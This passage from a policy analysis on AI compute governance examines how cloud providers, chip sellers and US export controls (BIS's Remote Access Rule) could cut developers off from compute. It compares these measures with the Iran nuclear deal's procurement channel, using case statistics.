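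The law has also changed since Egan and Heim wrote. Under the Remote Access Rule, BIS claims some authority over chips already installed abroad, but it cannot switch them off. Its main threat is to refuse a data centre more chips.

The bigger problem for the argument is that some of the largest developers, such as Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, get their capacity from a parent company. To suspend such a developer, the provider would have to suspend part of its own business. Egan and Heim recognised this gap, and thought the president would probably have to grant additional authority for their scheme to cover in-house computing.

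OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so in principle their providers could cut them off. But SpaceXAI would lose $3.1 billion a month if it suspended Anthropic. Anthropic also seems to have signed up for roughly 13 gigawatts, nearly half of it from equipment it will lease under the Broadcom deal. Whether an outsider could switch off those chips depends on who runs the buildings that house them.

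Restricting cloud access is therefore the more precise way to constrain developers that rent compute, and it works best on those whose business the provider doesn't depend on. For developers with their own data centres, delivery of the hardware is usually the last point at which an outsider can easily block their access to compute.

### Purchases that someone stopped

In the Megaspeed case, both a seller and a government acted on purchase records. NVIDIA ended sales to the company in June 2025, and BIS restricted it 17 months later.

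In October 2024, Reuters reported that the chip foundry TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made chip found in a Huawei AI processor matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The order record identified the customer only after someone had examined the finished processor, so the suspension could affect only later shipments.

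BIS can also stop deliveries by letter. In August 2022, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. That letter covered whole products and was not prompted by a suspicious order. The Remote Access Rule contains a narrower version of this power, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to particular recipients, on the grounds that the items present an unacceptable risk of diversion or prohibited use.

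A week before BIS released the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had imposed a "51% non-Chinese quota" on its cloud partners. If the quota applies to capacity, the number of GPUs an operator can rent to Chinese companies grows with the operator's size. An operator with 20,000 GPUs could still rent them 9,800, which for H100s is about 13 times BIS's threshold.

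It is hard to find public examples of cloud companies closing an account because of how much capacity the customer bought. Providers suspend customers for breaking their terms but have little reason to publicise it, so outsiders can't judge how often suspensions prevent harm or affect innocent customers.

### What the Iran procurement channel reviewed

The best-documented precedent for reviewing purchases in advance is the procurement channel set up under the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service), the channel covered nuclear goods, dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and any other item that the supplier's government thought could contribute to a breach of the agreement.

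The government of the supplying country submitted a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the parties to the agreement reviewed it and made a recommendation to the Council, which then decided whether to approve it. Each purchase also needed an Iranian signature certifying its use. According to procedures published by the European External Action Service (2016), Iran's atomic energy organisation signed for the nuclear programme, and another designated authority signed for other civilian purposes.

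Few proposals arrived. Frazier (2024), in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted 52 between January 2016 and December 2024, from five countries:

| Result | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37 | 71% |
| Not approved | 5 | 10% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 19% |

Decisions on proposals to the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel took 50 days on average. Some proposals were minor. Two of the ten that countries submitted in the first five months of 2017 were for temporary exports to display at an exhibition, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*.

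The channel was busiest early on. The United Nations (2017) counted 18 proposals by July 2017, and only 34 more followed in the next seven and a half years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and fear of American sanctions may have discouraged suppliers. The reviewers refused five proposals, but the totals exclude anything Iran bought without asking, so they can't establish how well the channel worked.

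A 50-day review would fit within the months that buyers wait for large chip orders, but it would be too slow for a cloud rental that starts the next day. It would also need far more staff than the Iran channel, which would have taken about 18 years to handle as many cases as the 104 customers flagged in the invented example.

Advance review also makes violations easier to prove. Investigators who found that Iran had imported a covered item without approval did not have to prove what the item was for, because the missing approval was itself a breach. An American developer that buys chips in the United States needs no such approval, so an investigator has to show that something else is wrong with the purchase.

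The channel was still operating in late 2024, while Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what the agreement allowed. Frazier also reports that France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained that Iran was making and storing thousands of advanced centrifuges without monitoring. The channel reviewed what Iran bought from abroad, so it had no control over centrifuges that Iran could build for itself.
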